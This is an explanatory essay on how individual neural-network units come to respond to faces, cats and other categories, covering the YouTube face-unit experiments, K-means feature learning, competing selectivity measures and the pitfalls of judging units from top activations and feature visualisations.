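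To check whether the face unit came from seeing faces, Le and colleagues used a face detector to remove every training picture with a detected face, then trained the network again. The accuracy of the best unit fell to 72.5%, slightly below the best copied patch. This is good evidence that the unit depends on faces in the data and not just on the architecture. A second control that removed the same number of pictures at random would make the evidence stronger, since the filtered collection was also smaller and probably had fewer people in it. The network trained on the filtered collection was still 5.5 points better than the untrained one, so some of the improvement from training comes from learning about pictures in general.

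### What 81.7% allows

An accuracy of 81.7% on 37,000 pictures means about 6,770 errors. Le and colleagues don't report how many were misses and how many were false alarms, and the unit's usefulness depends heavily on the balance between the two. The last column below shows what the precision would be if one picture in a hundred contained a face.

| If the errors were | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Precision on the test set | Precision at 1 in 100 |
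|---|---|---|---|---|
| All misses | 48% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| At the same rate for faces and distractors | 82% | 18% | 71% | 4% |
| All false alarms | 100% | 28% | 66% | 3% |

The face unit probably produced both misses and false alarms, since Le and colleagues report that its activations tended to be above zero for faces and below zero for distractors. Unless nearly all its errors were misses, it meets Gale and colleagues' minimum standard for a detector (more hits than misses, and more hits than false alarms). But more than a third of the test pictures showed faces. If the errors were spread evenly, somebody who used the unit to search ordinary video frames, where faces are rarer, would mostly find frames without faces.

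Le and colleagues also chose the unit and its threshold on the same pictures they used to report its accuracy. The usual practice is to choose on one set and report on another. With 37,000 test pictures, this probably inflates the accuracy by less than a percentage point. The selection matters more for how people interpret the 81.7%, which is the accuracy of the best of roughly 125,000 units. The paper doesn't report how many others came close.

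Another weakness is that the faces and the distractors came from different collections. Labeled Faces in the Wild consists of news photographs of people, and ImageNet covers thousands of kinds of object, so a unit could separate the two partly by background, framing or image quality. The same differences were present when the untrained units and copied patches were tested, and they did worse, but a trained unit may be more sensitive to those differences. The test for bodies doesn't have this problem, because the pictures with and without people came from the same black-and-white benchmark. The best trained unit scored 10.3 points higher than the best untrained one on that test, which makes me more confident that the selectivity is real.

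Le and colleagues also tested invariance. They shifted and rescaled ten pictures of faces, used ten sequences of heads turning in depth, and plotted the unit's average activation. Le's slides show shifts of up to 20 pixels, turns of up to 90 degrees and sizes from 0.4 to 1.6 times the original. The team concluded that the unit was robust to all three changes. But ten faces is a small sample, and an average can hide a collapse in activation for a single face. The test also included no distractors, so it can't show whether a threshold that still detects a turned face would accept more distractors.

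As further support, "Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning" presents the 48 test pictures that activated the unit most and a picture synthesised to activate it as strongly as possible.

### The cat unit

The cat unit became the famous one. Dean and Ng (2012) announced the work on Google's blog in *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I.*, which compared the network to a newborn brain that watches YouTube for a week. They wrote that one of the network's artificial neurons had "learned to respond strongly to pictures of... cats".

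The cat unit had the lowest test accuracy of the three. Its test set had 10,000 cat faces and 18,409 other pictures, so its accuracy of 74.6% means it made about 7,200 errors. It could have missed as many as 72% of the cats, or accepted as many as 39% of the other pictures. It would fail Gale and colleagues' standard if more than about 70% of its errors were misses. Its accuracy was still 8.6 points higher than that of the best unit before training, so the network had learned something that helps to distinguish cats, though "cat detector" overstates how well the unit did this.

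### K-means on random patches

The second experiment used much simpler methods and far less computing power. In *Emergence of Object-Selective Features in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Coates, Karpathy and Ng downloaded the thumbnails of 1.4 million YouTube videos, converted them to greyscale, and cut out 57 million patches of 32 by 32 pixels at random positions and scales. Most patches looked like clutter. The team estimated that much less than 0.1% of them, or fewer than 57,000, contained a well-framed face.

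Their network alternates between two procedures, one that learns selective units and one that groups them into more invariant units. The first is a variant of K-means. After standardising the patches, it looks for a set of filters, the columns of $D$, that minimises

$$\sum_i \lVert D c_i - x_i\rVert^2 \quad\text{with each filter of length 1 and at most one non-zero number in each } c_i$$

The method therefore approximates each patch $x_i$ with a single filter, scaled up or down. One can think of this as K-means on directions, or as sparse coding with only one active unit per patch.

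The second procedure is single-link clustering. It starts a group with one random filter, then repeatedly adds every filter within a set distance of any member. It stops when no more filters qualify or when the distance between the two members furthest apart reaches a limit. The pooled unit's activation is the largest activation in its group. Because the group grows in a chain, it can contain filters that look quite different, as long as intermediate filters connect them.

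Coates and colleagues use three random variables, $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, to explain why this is useful. $X$ and $Y$ are each a random number multiplied by the same randomly varying scale, while $Z$ has its own scale. $X$ and $Y$ are uncorrelated, but because they share a scale, they tend to be large at the same time. In images, $X$ and $Y$ could be the responses of two edge filters with the same orientation and slightly different positions, and $Z$ the response of a filter with another orientation.

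The three values define a point in space, and rescaling each point to length 1 puts all the points on a sphere. When the shared scale is large and $Z$ is small, the point lands near the equator, in the plane of $X$ and $Y$. When $Z$ dominates, it lands near a pole. The points therefore form a dense belt around the equator and a dense patch at each pole, with few points between them. K-means places centres in all the dense regions. Single-link clustering then joins the centres around the belt, because each is close to the next, but doesn't join them to the centres at the poles, which are too far away. The pooled unit responds to any mixture of $X$ and $Y$ but not to $Z$, so it keeps responding when the edge moves and stops when the edge turns.

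The full network applies both procedures twice. It divides a patch into 16 squares of 8 by 8 pixels and learns 6,400 filters for them. It then groups the filters into 128 pooled units, so a patch becomes a list of 2,048 numbers, 128 for each square. K-means learns 150,000 second-layer units from these lists, and the clustering groups those units. The run took three days on 30 machines.

The number of units matters because K-means with few centres tends to leave rare groups without a centre of their own, as in the example with ten distant points. With 150,000 units for 57 million patches, there is one unit for every 380 patches. If faces made up 0.1% of the patches and received units in proportion, they would get 150 units. With only 1,000 units in total, they would get one.

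To look for face units, Coates and colleagues used tens of thousands of pictures from Labeled Faces in the Wild, including shifted and rescaled copies, and several hundred thousand pictures without faces. They scored each unit by the area under its precision-recall curve:

| Detector | Area |
|---|---|
| Best second-layer unit | 86% |
| Best pooled second-layer unit | 80% |
| Linear classifier trained with labels | 77% |
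| Best single-layer K-means unit | 64% |

(These areas are not comparable with Le and colleagues' accuracies, which measure something else on a different set of pictures.)

The team had trained the single-layer units directly on whole patches, using a smaller collection with more faces to help them. On the full collection, single-layer K-means learned only edges and arcs, and its area was about 45%. This fits the argument that faces don't form a cluster in raw pixels. It may also explain why K-means did poorly in Le and colleagues' comparison, where it used a single layer with 30,000 centres on small pictures.

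The labelled classifier could only compute a weighted sum of pixels, whereas the K-means unit worked on the output of an earlier layer. The comparison therefore shows only that a second layer can improve performance on this task more than labels do. A labelled classifier trained on the same 2,048 numbers would have been a fairer comparison, and it would probably have outperformed the K-means unit.

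The best second-layer units respond to faces at a particular position and size. The pooled unit, which combines several of them, responds to faces over a wider range but scores six points lower on the test. Coates and colleagues suspect that its 80% score understates how well it detects faces, because the faces that activated it most strongly on YouTube seemed to vary more than those in the test set. That could be true, but a unit's strongest activations are little evidence of how many faces it misses.

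### Framing, and the limits of one category

People who film a face usually put it near the middle of the picture and let it fill much of the frame. If the training pictures keep that framing, the faces are already roughly aligned and separated from their surroundings, much as they are in the sorted collections. A network could then develop a face unit partly because of how people framed the videos.

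Random patches remove most of this help. A patch is as likely to contain part of a face and some background as a whole face, and whole faces appear at many sizes and positions. In his doctoral thesis, *Demystifying Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Coates (2012) contrasts these patches with the 200-by-200 frames in the Google experiment, which are more likely to contain a complete object somewhere. He adds that the larger network still had to learn to handle large shifts in an object's position within the frame. Face units formed in both experiments, so they don't seem to need careful framing.

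However, random cropping doesn't change what people choose to film. Faces were the most common object in the thumbnails, and presumably most were upright. Because faces were so common, Coates and colleagues searched only for face units, and they describe learning more kinds of object as the main remaining problem. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that the method would produce a unit for a less common category, such as cats. They still conclude that almost any existing method would find such features if it ran at a large enough scale. Le and colleagues' results are evidence against that conclusion, because their K-means and ordinary autoencoders also ran on 1,000 machines for three days, and on faces both did worse than a patch copied from a training picture.

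### What became of these methods

A year later, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, repeated the Google experiment on three machines with graphics processors. They trained a very similar network, with 1.8 billion weights, on 10 million YouTube thumbnails. Its best units reached an accuracy of 88.2% for faces, 80.2% for upper bodies and 73.0% for cats. Always answering "no" would give 64.7%.

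The face result is considerably stronger than the original. An accuracy of 88.2% means that the unit caught at least two thirds of the faces in the test set, with a precision of at least 75%, however its errors were split between misses and false positives. It therefore meets the minimum standard for a detector. But the team used the central part of each thumbnail, which may have brought back some of the framing that random patches had removed. The replication was also not very independent, because Andrew Ng co-wrote both papers (and the K-means study), and Quoc Le helped to reproduce the results.

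The same team then trained a network with 11.2 billion weights on the same pictures, and its best units were less selective, at 86.5% for faces, 74.5% for upper bodies and 69.4% for cats. The team called this surprising and suggested that networks of this size might need new algorithms or new ways of analysing them. Adding nonlinearities and extensively tuning the settings improved the figures only slightly. The result counts against the idea that more computing power alone would turn the weak cat unit into a good one, but it doesn't show that larger networks are worse in general, because the team had kept nearly the same design.

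Le and colleagues also wanted to use the unlabelled pictures to improve an ordinary classifier. They took a network trained without labels on YouTube and ImageNet pictures and trained it further with labels to recognise about 22,000 categories. It reached 15.8% accuracy, compared with a previous best of 9.3%. Dean and Ng credited this improvement to the vast amounts of unlabelled data. But the same network reached 13.6% when it started from random weights and learned only from labels, so about two thirds of the improvement did not require unlabelled training.

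AlexNet appeared later in 2012, and most vision researchers followed its supervised approach for several years. Synced's *NeurIPS 2022 Announces Its Outstanding Main Track Papers* (2022) reports that AlexNet won that year's NeurIPS Test of Time award. ICML's *Test of Time Award* (2022) lists the paper by Le and colleagues as an honourable mention. When training without labels became competitive again, the leading methods mostly used other tasks, such as crop-matching, instead of sparse reconstruction.

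## How is selectivity measured, and why do the measures disagree?

Le and colleagues scored their face unit by accuracy, while Coates and colleagues scored theirs by the area under the precision-recall curve. One score can't be converted into the other, and researchers also use several other measures. The choice of measure can greatly change how selective a unit appears. AlexNet's unit 1199, the Monarch unit in layer fc6, scores almost perfectly on one measure and very poorly on another.

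| Measure | What it measures | Unit 1199 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision in the top 60 | Share of Monarchs among the 60 highest activations | 0.98 |
| Mean selectivity | Gap between the average activation for Monarchs and for everything else | 0.92 |
| Area under the ROC curve | Chance that a random Monarch has a higher activation than a random other picture | 0.85 to 0.96 |
| Maximum informedness | Hit rate minus false-alarm rate, at the best threshold | 0.82 |
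| Recall at perfect precision | Share of Monarchs with a higher activation than every other picture | At most 0.05 |
| Localist selectivity | Whether every Monarch has a higher activation than every other picture | No |

Gale and colleagues report all of these scores except the ROC area and the recall at perfect precision, whose ranges can be calculated from the counts they give. They used only the 721,536 photographs that AlexNet classified correctly, out of about 1.3 million. This probably makes the unit look a little better than it is, because the Monarch photographs that AlexNet misclassified are likely to have activated the unit only weakly.

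### The top 60 pictures

The term "object detector" comes from *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, by Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015). They compared two networks with AlexNet's design, one trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object and the other 205 kinds of scene. For each unit, they took the 60 pictures that activated it most and kept only the region of each picture that the unit responded to. Online workers then named a common theme, such as "lamps" or "legs", and marked the pictures that didn't fit it.

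$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{pictures that fit the theme}}{60}$$

About 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above the 75% cut-off. The themes included colours, textures and whole scenes as well as objects, so a unit counts as an object detector only if it passes the cut-off and its theme is an object.

This precision measure excludes every picture outside the top 60, including 95% of the Monarchs for unit 1199. It also can't show that a theme is too broad. If all 60 pictures show Monarchs, the precision is 100% whether the theme is "Monarch", "insect" or "animal".

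Gale and colleagues replaced the workers with ImageNet's own labels, and scored each unit by the largest share of the 60 pictures that belonged to any one class. This makes the test stricter, because ImageNet has separate classes for different kinds of dog, such as the flat-coated retriever. A unit that responded equally to all dogs would score badly for each of those classes, both on this measure and on the others they applied to AlexNet. Their failure to find a detector for any of the 1,000 classes therefore doesn't rule out a good detector for dogs in general.

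### Comparing averages

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used a measure that takes every picture into account. They found the class with the highest average activation, $\mu_{\max}$, and compared it with the average for all other classes, $\mu_{\text{rest}}$:

$$\text{mean selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

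If activations are never negative, the score ranges from 0, when the averages are equal, to 1, when only one class activates the unit. Gale and colleagues call this score class-conditional mean activity selectivity (CCMAS). Morcos and colleagues note that a unit with a little information about every class would get a low score.

The measure ignores how the activations are spread around the averages. Unit 1199 has an average activation of 39.2 for Monarchs, and its score of 0.92 implies an average of about 1.6 for everything else. This second average is low mainly because the unit's activation is exactly 0 for about 83% of the pictures. The average is about 10 among the non-Monarch pictures that do activate the unit. Comparing Monarchs with only those pictures would give a score of about 0.6.

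Gale and colleagues constructed two examples to show how misleading this measure can be. A unit that responds only to one picture from a large class scores a perfect 1. A unit that responds slightly more to every member of a class than to anything else scores only 0.06, although a threshold could separate the class perfectly.

The measures also disagree on real units. Unit 582 in fc6 has a mean selectivity of 0.93 for one class, but only one of the 100 pictures that activate it most belongs to that class. Unit 0 in the next layer, fc7, scores 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, but the most common class among its top pictures is the orangutan. Of the 2,239 units that Gale and colleagues tested in fc7, 1,487 had a mean selectivity above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9.

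### Perfect separation

In symbols, a unit is localist for a category $A$ if

$$\min_{x\in A} a(x) > \max_{x\notin A} a(x)$$

The localist standard gives only a yes or a no, so a unit that misses it by one picture gets the same result as a unit that responds at random. Recall at perfect precision is a graded version of this standard. It is the share of the category's members whose activation is higher than $\max_{x\notin A} a(x)$, the highest activation for any picture outside the category. A localist unit scores 1.

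The highest score Gale and colleagues found was 0.08, for another Monarch unit, number 255 in fc7. Its precision in the top 60 was 0.97. They also calculated recall at 95% precision, which allows a few false alarms, and got similar results.

Recall at perfect precision depends on a single picture from outside the category, the one that activates the unit most, so one mislabelled photograph could reduce an excellent unit's score to almost zero. Adding pictures from outside the category can lower the score but never raise it, so a high score is much harder to get with 720,000 such pictures than with a few hundred.

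*When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (2018) points out that the experimenter has to decide which inputs a network can reasonably be expected to tell apart. The localist units that Bowers and colleagues reported only had to separate one letter or word from the rest of a small vocabulary. The difference between those networks and AlexNet may therefore be partly due to the different tests.

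### Informedness and the base rate

Powers (2020), in *Evaluation*, recommends a measure called informedness, which for a yes-or-no decision is the hit rate $h$ minus the false-alarm rate $f$. Maximum informedness is the highest value at any threshold $t$:

$$\max_t\,\big[h(t)-f(t)\big]$$

A unit that responds at random has an informedness of about 0 at every threshold, and a localist unit reaches 1. Informedness doesn't depend on how common the category is, because $h$ uses only pictures from the category and $f$ uses only the others. Precision mixes the two groups. If there are $c$ other pictures for every member of the category, then

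$$\text{precision}=\frac{h}{h+cf}$$

For Monarchs in this collection, $c$ is about 580. Maximum informedness gives the two rates equal weight, so one missed Monarch counts as much as 580 false alarms. Someone searching the collection for Monarchs would set a much higher threshold.

Unit 3290 has the highest informedness, scoring 0.91 for Monarchs. Gale and colleagues report that its false-alarm rate at the best threshold is still above 99%, and conclude that even the most selective units are poor detectors.

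An informedness of 0.91 means the false-alarm rate is at most 9%. The reported figure is instead one minus the precision, as it was for unit 1199.

Even with that meaning, the figure is slightly too high. If 9% of the 720,295 other pictures crossed the threshold, they would produce about 64,800 false alarms. If all 1,241 Monarchs crossed it too, false alarms would make up 98.1% of the pictures above the threshold, and a lower hit rate would reduce that share.

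The figure for unit 1199, also "above 99%", has the same problem. Its activation is 0 for 72 Monarchs, so its hit rate can't exceed 94.2% at any useful threshold. Its informedness is 0.82, so its false-alarm rate is at most 12.2% and the share of false alarms at most 98.7%. The share would pass 99% at a threshold just above zero, but the informedness there would be only about 0.77. In the accepted manuscript of the published article, Gale and colleagues keep both statements, although they label the plotted quantity "false alarm proportion".

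The error is small, since a precision of 2% is hardly better than 1%. The base rate matters much more. If half the pictures in the probe set were Monarchs, at least 92% of those above unit 3290's threshold would be Monarchs, and if one in ten were, the figure would be at least 55% at the same threshold. The 98% is therefore largely a result of testing one class against 999 others.

Gale and colleagues' minimum standard for a detector is more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. Whether a unit meets it also depends on the base rate. Here, a unit that detects just over half of the Monarchs needs a false-alarm rate below about 0.09%. That is sensible for searching this collection, but very demanding as a test of what the unit has learned. Gale and colleagues report recall at 100% and 95% precision, but their standard requires only a precision above 50%. Their summary scores therefore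 show that none of the 5,210 units is close to perfect, but not whether any meets the minimum.

### Areas under curves

The measures so far either choose one threshold or use none. Two others combine the results from all thresholds. The ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold falls. The area under it equals the chance that a random member of the category has a higher activation than a random picture of something else, with ties counted as half:

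$$\text{ROC area}=P\big(a(x_A)>a(x_{\text{other}})\big)+\tfrac12 P\big(a(x_A)=a(x_{\text{other}})\big)$$

A unit that responds at random has an ROC area of 0.5. For unit 1199, a threshold just above zero gives a hit rate of 94% and a false-alarm rate of about 17%. These rates and the unit's maximum informedness of 0.82 put its ROC area between 0.85 and 0.96.

One can estimate the area under the precision-recall curve by setting the threshold at each member of the category in turn and averaging the precision:

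$$\text{precision-recall area}\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{precision at member } i$$

The two areas can rank units differently. Suppose a probe set has ten pictures, two of which show faces. Unit A has its highest and sixth-highest activations for the faces, and unit B has its third- and fourth-highest. The last column shows the results when the probe set contains ten copies of every picture without a face.

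| | ROC area | Precision-recall area | Precision-recall area, ten times as many other pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A (faces 1st and 6th) | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Unit B (faces 3rd and 4th) | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.07 |

The ROC area is the same for both units and doesn't change when faces become rarer. The precision-recall area is higher for unit A, which has a face at the top of its ranking, and falls for both units when faces become rarer. The 86% that Coates and colleagues reported for their best face unit would also be lower on a probe set with fewer faces.

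McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove a more general result in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. When a picture from the category ranks just below one from outside it, swapping the two raises the ROC area by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises the precision-recall area more near the top than near the bottom. They use this to reject the common claim that the precision-recall area is always the better choice for rare categories, and argue that the choice should depend on which mistakes matter. Mistakes near the top matter most to somebody who will look only at the highest-ranked pictures.

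Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, seem to disagree, because they warn against relying on the ROC area and attribute its failures to rare categories. But they ask whether a measure can detect that a unit has been given the wrong name, which is a different question. They took units with suitable labels and either deleted half of the labels at random or added wrong ones until there were twice as many. A useful measure's score should fall after either change.

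Adding wrong labels never lowered precision among the highest activations, just as replacing "Monarch" with the broader label "insect" doesn't lower it. The paper calls this measure recall because it treats the label as a prediction of the activation. Deleting labels lowered the area under the ROC curve for only 53% of the units and lowered a rescaled version of informedness for 64%.

The reason is again the base rate. Suppose a unit responds perfectly to a category that makes up 1% of the pictures, but half of the pictures in that category are missing their labels. The unlabelled pictures count as false alarms, but they make up only about 0.5% of the pictures counted as outside the category. Informedness therefore falls from 1 to 0.995, while precision falls from 1 to 0.5. Similarly, a unit that responded to every kind of butterfly could have an informedness close to 1 for Monarchs.

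The precision-recall area, correlation and the overlap score described below all passed both checks on real units. When Oikarinen and colleagues tested the measures by matching units to names already known to be correct, correlation scored highest, at 0.88 out of 1. The ROC area scored 0.76 and the precision-recall area 0.69. Most of the units tested were output units, so the ranking may be different for hidden units.

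The precision-recall area also gives a counterexample to Gale and colleagues' broadest conclusion, that networks of this type do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. Zhou and colleagues tested units from their scene network on 8,220 pictures in which people had outlined and named the objects. The bed unit had an area of 0.81. An area above 0.75 is possible only if some threshold gives both a hit rate and a precision above 50%. If the precision never exceeded 50% once the hit rate had passed 50%, the area could be at most 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The bed unit therefore meets the minimum standard for a detector at the base rate in those pictures.

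Gale and colleagues don't discuss this result. It is the best of the eight that Zhou and colleagues illustrate, and the others range from 0.13 for wardrobes to 0.48 for mountains. So "object detector" is a fair description of the bed unit, but a precision above 75% in the top 60 pictures is not enough to justify that label.

### Overlap with labelled regions

Bau, Zhou and colleagues, in *Network Dissection*, define the overlap score used in the rotation tests. It needs an activation at each position in a picture, so it works only for convolutional units and can't score unit 1199. For each unit, they set a threshold that the activation exceeds at 0.5% of all positions in a large collection of pictures. They enlarge the unit's map to the size of the picture and mark the region above the threshold, $M(x)$. They then compare this with the region that people have labelled as showing a concept,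 $L(x)$:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{\sum_x |M(x)\cap L(x)|}{\sum_x |M(x)\cup L(x)|}$$

The overlap is the area that the two regions share divided by the area that at least one of them covers. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if this overlap is above 0.04.

A cut-off of 0.04 is low. If the marked and labelled regions have the same total area, an overlap of 0.04 means that only 7.7% of what the unit marks falls in the labelled region. That is still about 15 times the share expected if the unit marked 0.5% of positions at random. Passing the cut-off therefore shows that a unit matches a concept better than chance, but not that it detects the concept well.

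The fixed threshold also puts large concepts at a disadvantage. If a concept fills more than about an eighth of the total area, a unit that marks 0.5% of the total area can't reach 0.04, even if every marked position is correct.

Bau and colleagues say that changing the cut-off changes how many units count as detectors but not how the networks rank. This supports using the score to compare networks, but not to claim that a network has a particular number of detectors.

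Gale and colleagues checked the units with the highest overlap scores for buses in three networks. They used 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of which showed school buses, trolleybuses or minibuses.

| Network and training labels | Overlap | Buses in the top 100 | Mean selectivity | Average activation: buses, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, objects | 0.11 | 0 | 0.52 | 72.5, 22.8 |
| GoogLeNet, scenes | 0.17 | 27 | 0.55 | 41.0, 11.8 |
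| VGG-16, scenes | 0.15 | 53 | 0.82 | 157.6, 15.2 |

The first unit is nearly the opposite of the Monarch unit. Its average activation is three times as high for buses as for other things, yet none of its top 100 pictures shows a bus. It seems to respond moderately to most buses and more strongly to something else, so someone looking only at its top pictures would not call it a bus unit. Another unit in the same network has a lower overlap score, 0.08, but 58 of its top 100 pictures show buses.

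Gale and colleagues conclude from such results that Network Dissection gives misleading estimates of selectivity. They are right that a high overlap score doesn't make a unit a good bus detector, but the comparison is a little unfair because the overlap score uses labelled regions, whereas an ImageNet photograph has one label for the whole picture. If a unit responds to a bus in a street scene labelled as something else, the response counts as a false alarm.

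### What carries over to training without labels

All these measures use labels only after training, so they apply equally well to networks trained without them. The results for AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16 do not carry over to such networks, because those three learned from labels. Training on ImageNet's classes should, if anything, favour units that match those classes. Training without labels does not specifically reward separating Monarchs from other butterflies, so the risk of testing the wrong category is greater.

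Bau and colleagues scored ten versions of AlexNet trained on self-supervised tasks, such as adding colour to grey pictures. They found many units that matched textures and relatively few that matched objects. But the method compares each unit with a list of 1,197 concepts, so it does not count consistent responses to anything outside the list.

Mean selectivity requires activations that are never negative, so it can fail for some of these networks. Le and colleagues' face unit, for example, tends to be above zero for faces and below zero for other pictures. If its average activation were 1 for faces and −1 for other pictures, the formula would divide by zero. The ROC area and informedness don't have this problem, because they depend only on the order of the activations.

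Informedness also allows a rough comparison between the YouTube experiments and AlexNet. The 2012 face unit's best accuracy was 81.7%, on a test set where 35% of the pictures showed faces. Its maximum informedness at the thresholds tested was therefore between 0.48 and 0.72, depending on how many of the errors were misses and how many were false alarms. The 2013 unit's accuracy was 88.2%, which gives a range of 0.67 to 0.82. The Monarch units in AlexNet scored 0.82 and 0.91. The face units therefore separated their category no better than the best units from labelled training, and probably less well, although separating faces from random objects is a different task from separating one butterfly from 999 other classes.

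### Matching the measure to the claim

The ROC area and maximum informedness are the best measures for supporting the claim that at least one unit separates a category from other things better than chance. Neither depends on the base rate, and both have a known value for a unit that responds at random. A high overlap score is also good evidence for this claim. Researchers who searched many units or categories for the best score need to compare it with the best score that chance would produce in the same search.

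Showing that a unit is a good detector requires its hit rate and precision at the same threshold, along with the category's base rate in the setting where the unit would be used. The area under the precision-recall curve is a reasonable summary if the probe set has that base rate. Precision in the top 60 leaves out the hit rate, and informedness leaves out the base rate, so neither is enough. Localist selectivity would be enough for the pictures tested, but is far stricter than most uses require.

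Researchers who claim that most units in a layer are selective need to report the scores of all the units or a random sample, not just the best ones. The ROC area is safer for this claim than mean selectivity, which can be high simply because a unit's output is usually zero. A count of units above a cut-off is useful for comparing layers or networks, as long as the cut-off and the list of categories stay the same.

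## Can example images and automatic descriptions tell us what a unit responds to?

Researchers must choose a category before they can calculate a unit's hit rate or ROC area. In a network trained without labels, they don't know beforehand which category a unit might match, so they usually guess one from the inputs that activate the unit most. More recently, they have used language models to make the guess. Both kinds of guess are hypotheses, and many fail when tested.

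### The highest activations

A list of the ten or twenty pictures that activate a unit most shows only its strongest activations. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a unit's effect comes from such activations. They switched off each unit of ResNet-50, one at a time, and recorded how the network's accuracy and error changed on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. On average, the 100 photographs that activated a unit most accounted for 1.5% of its total effect, and the top 15 accounted for 0.26%. A photograph in the top 100 had seven to eight times the effect of an average one, but 100 photographs are too few to account for much of the total.

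Images that activate a unit less strongly often show something different from its top images, rather than weaker examples of the same thing. Unit 136 in a late layer, for example, responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and less strongly to dog-like animals. Someone who saw only its top images would call it a skiing unit and miss its response to the animals.

The top pictures can also share more than one thing. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) describes a unit that responds to spider webs, but nearly all of its top pictures also contain a spider. The fifth-highest picture shows a web with no spider, and pictures made from the word "spider" activate the unit only weakly.

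Bouanani and colleagues automatically separate features that appear together by pairing each top picture with the most similar picture that activates the unit less than average. If the second picture shows a spider without a web, the spider can't be what the unit responds to. Names chosen this way activated the units more strongly, on average, than names from three existing methods. The method can also subtract too much. For one elephant unit, the paired pictures showed other animals in similar surroundings, so the method moved away from animals altogether and chose the name "elephant tree", a plant.

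### One unit with several apparent meanings

The name given to a unit can also depend on which collection the examples come from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran sentences from four collections through BERT, a language model that learned from unlabelled text. For each of a random selection of units in the last layer, they read the ten sentences that activated the unit most.

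The sentences that activated unit 221 most strongly asked about the meaning of songs when they came from the website Quora, began with the date of an event when they came from Wikipedia, and described people taking something out of a pocket or briefcase when they came from novels. Each list alone looked like good evidence of what the unit responds to, but the three patterns were unrelated. Across the four collections of text, units showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

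Two annotators judged each list without knowing whether it contained top sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the lists from single units and 14% of the lists of random sentences. But they also found one in 82% of the lists from random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of all the units. So a clear pattern in a unit's top ten sentences is not evidence that the unit itself is special.

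Bolukbasi and colleagues explain most of this by geometry. Each sentence can be treated as a point whose coordinates are the activations of the 768 units. Sentences with similar content lie close together, and each collection occupies its own region. The top sentences for any direction lie at the edge of a region, where they are often neighbours, so they tend to resemble each other. In a different collection, the sentences at the edge are different, so they may have something else in common.

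Within a single collection, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily as a unit's activation increased for 23% to 30% of the word-unit pairs the team checked. Only 7% of the pairs did so in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages. Some units may therefore track something that holds across collections, but a researcher with only one collection can't tell which.

The result for random directions doesn't hold for every network. In AlexNet, a random rotation removed most of the matches between units and labelled concepts, so its units differ from arbitrary mixtures of units. The warning about relying on one collection applies more widely, including to a vision unit tested only on ImageNet.

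### Pictures made to activate a unit

Instead of searching a collection, researchers can construct a picture that activates the unit as strongly as possible. This is called activation maximisation, or feature visualisation:

$$x^*=\arg\max_x a(x)$$

To make an image that strongly activates a unit, researchers usually start from random noise, calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the activation, adjust all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeat. Le and colleagues used this kind of optimisation to produce their picture of a face in 2012.

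Without further constraints, the result often looks like noise. Most possible arrangements of pixels look like nothing anyone would photograph, and some of them activate a unit more than any photograph does. Gale and colleagues therefore used a method that searches the inputs of an image generator, a second network $G$ that turns a list of 4,096 numbers, $z$, into a realistic picture:

$$z^*=\arg\max_z a(G(z))$$

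The full method adds small terms for realism and variety. The generator acts as a prior, a built-in preference for natural-looking pictures, so some of what a viewer recognises may come from the generator and not from the unit.

Gale and colleagues made 100 such pictures for each of 3,299 units in AlexNet and arranged each set in a panel. Five or six volunteers per panel said whether the pictures had an object, animal or place in common, and named it if they did. A shared colour, shape or texture did not count.

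| Layer | Panels | "Yes" answers | Units where at least 80% of viewers said "yes" | Names matching the class of the top photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 256 | 21.7% | 4.3% | 34% |
| fc6 | 2,048 | 21.0% | 3.1% | 23% |
| Output | 995 | 71.2% | 59.3% | 95% |

(The last column covers only the units that passed the 80% mark, which is about 11 units in conv5.)

The output units provide a check on the method because training assigned each of them a category, yet about four in ten failed to reach the 80% mark. If the method missed object units in the hidden layers at the same rate, the true proportions of object units there would be about 7% and 5%, which is still very low.

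Even when people agree on what a picture shows, it may not match how the unit responds to photographs. Viewers saw dogs in the picture for unit 183 in conv5. The photograph that activated the unit most also showed a dog, a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest mean selectivity was "monitor".

### When the pictures mislead

Someone who controls a network can make its visualisations show almost anything. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, added a small circuit to GoogLeNet, an image classifier. Part of the circuit distinguishes photographs from the artificial pictures produced while optimising a visualisation. The altered unit still responds to photographs as the original did, for example to feathers, but it responds to artificial pictures like a different unit, such as one for doughnuts or one tuned to a fixed pattern resembling the Mona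 Lisa. When the team did this to every unit in the last layer, accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

Most networks contain no such trick, so Geirhos and colleagues also checked an ordinary GoogLeNet. They made a visualisation for each output unit and compared its activations in earlier layers with those of photographs from the same class. Through the first two thirds of the network, the activations for a "cat" visualisation were about as similar to those for cat photographs as the activations for photographs of unrelated classes were. The similarity rose only in the last third. This is good evidence that the network processes visualisations and photographs differently, but the check used only one visualisation method, which had no image generator. Using a generator might make the activations more similar.

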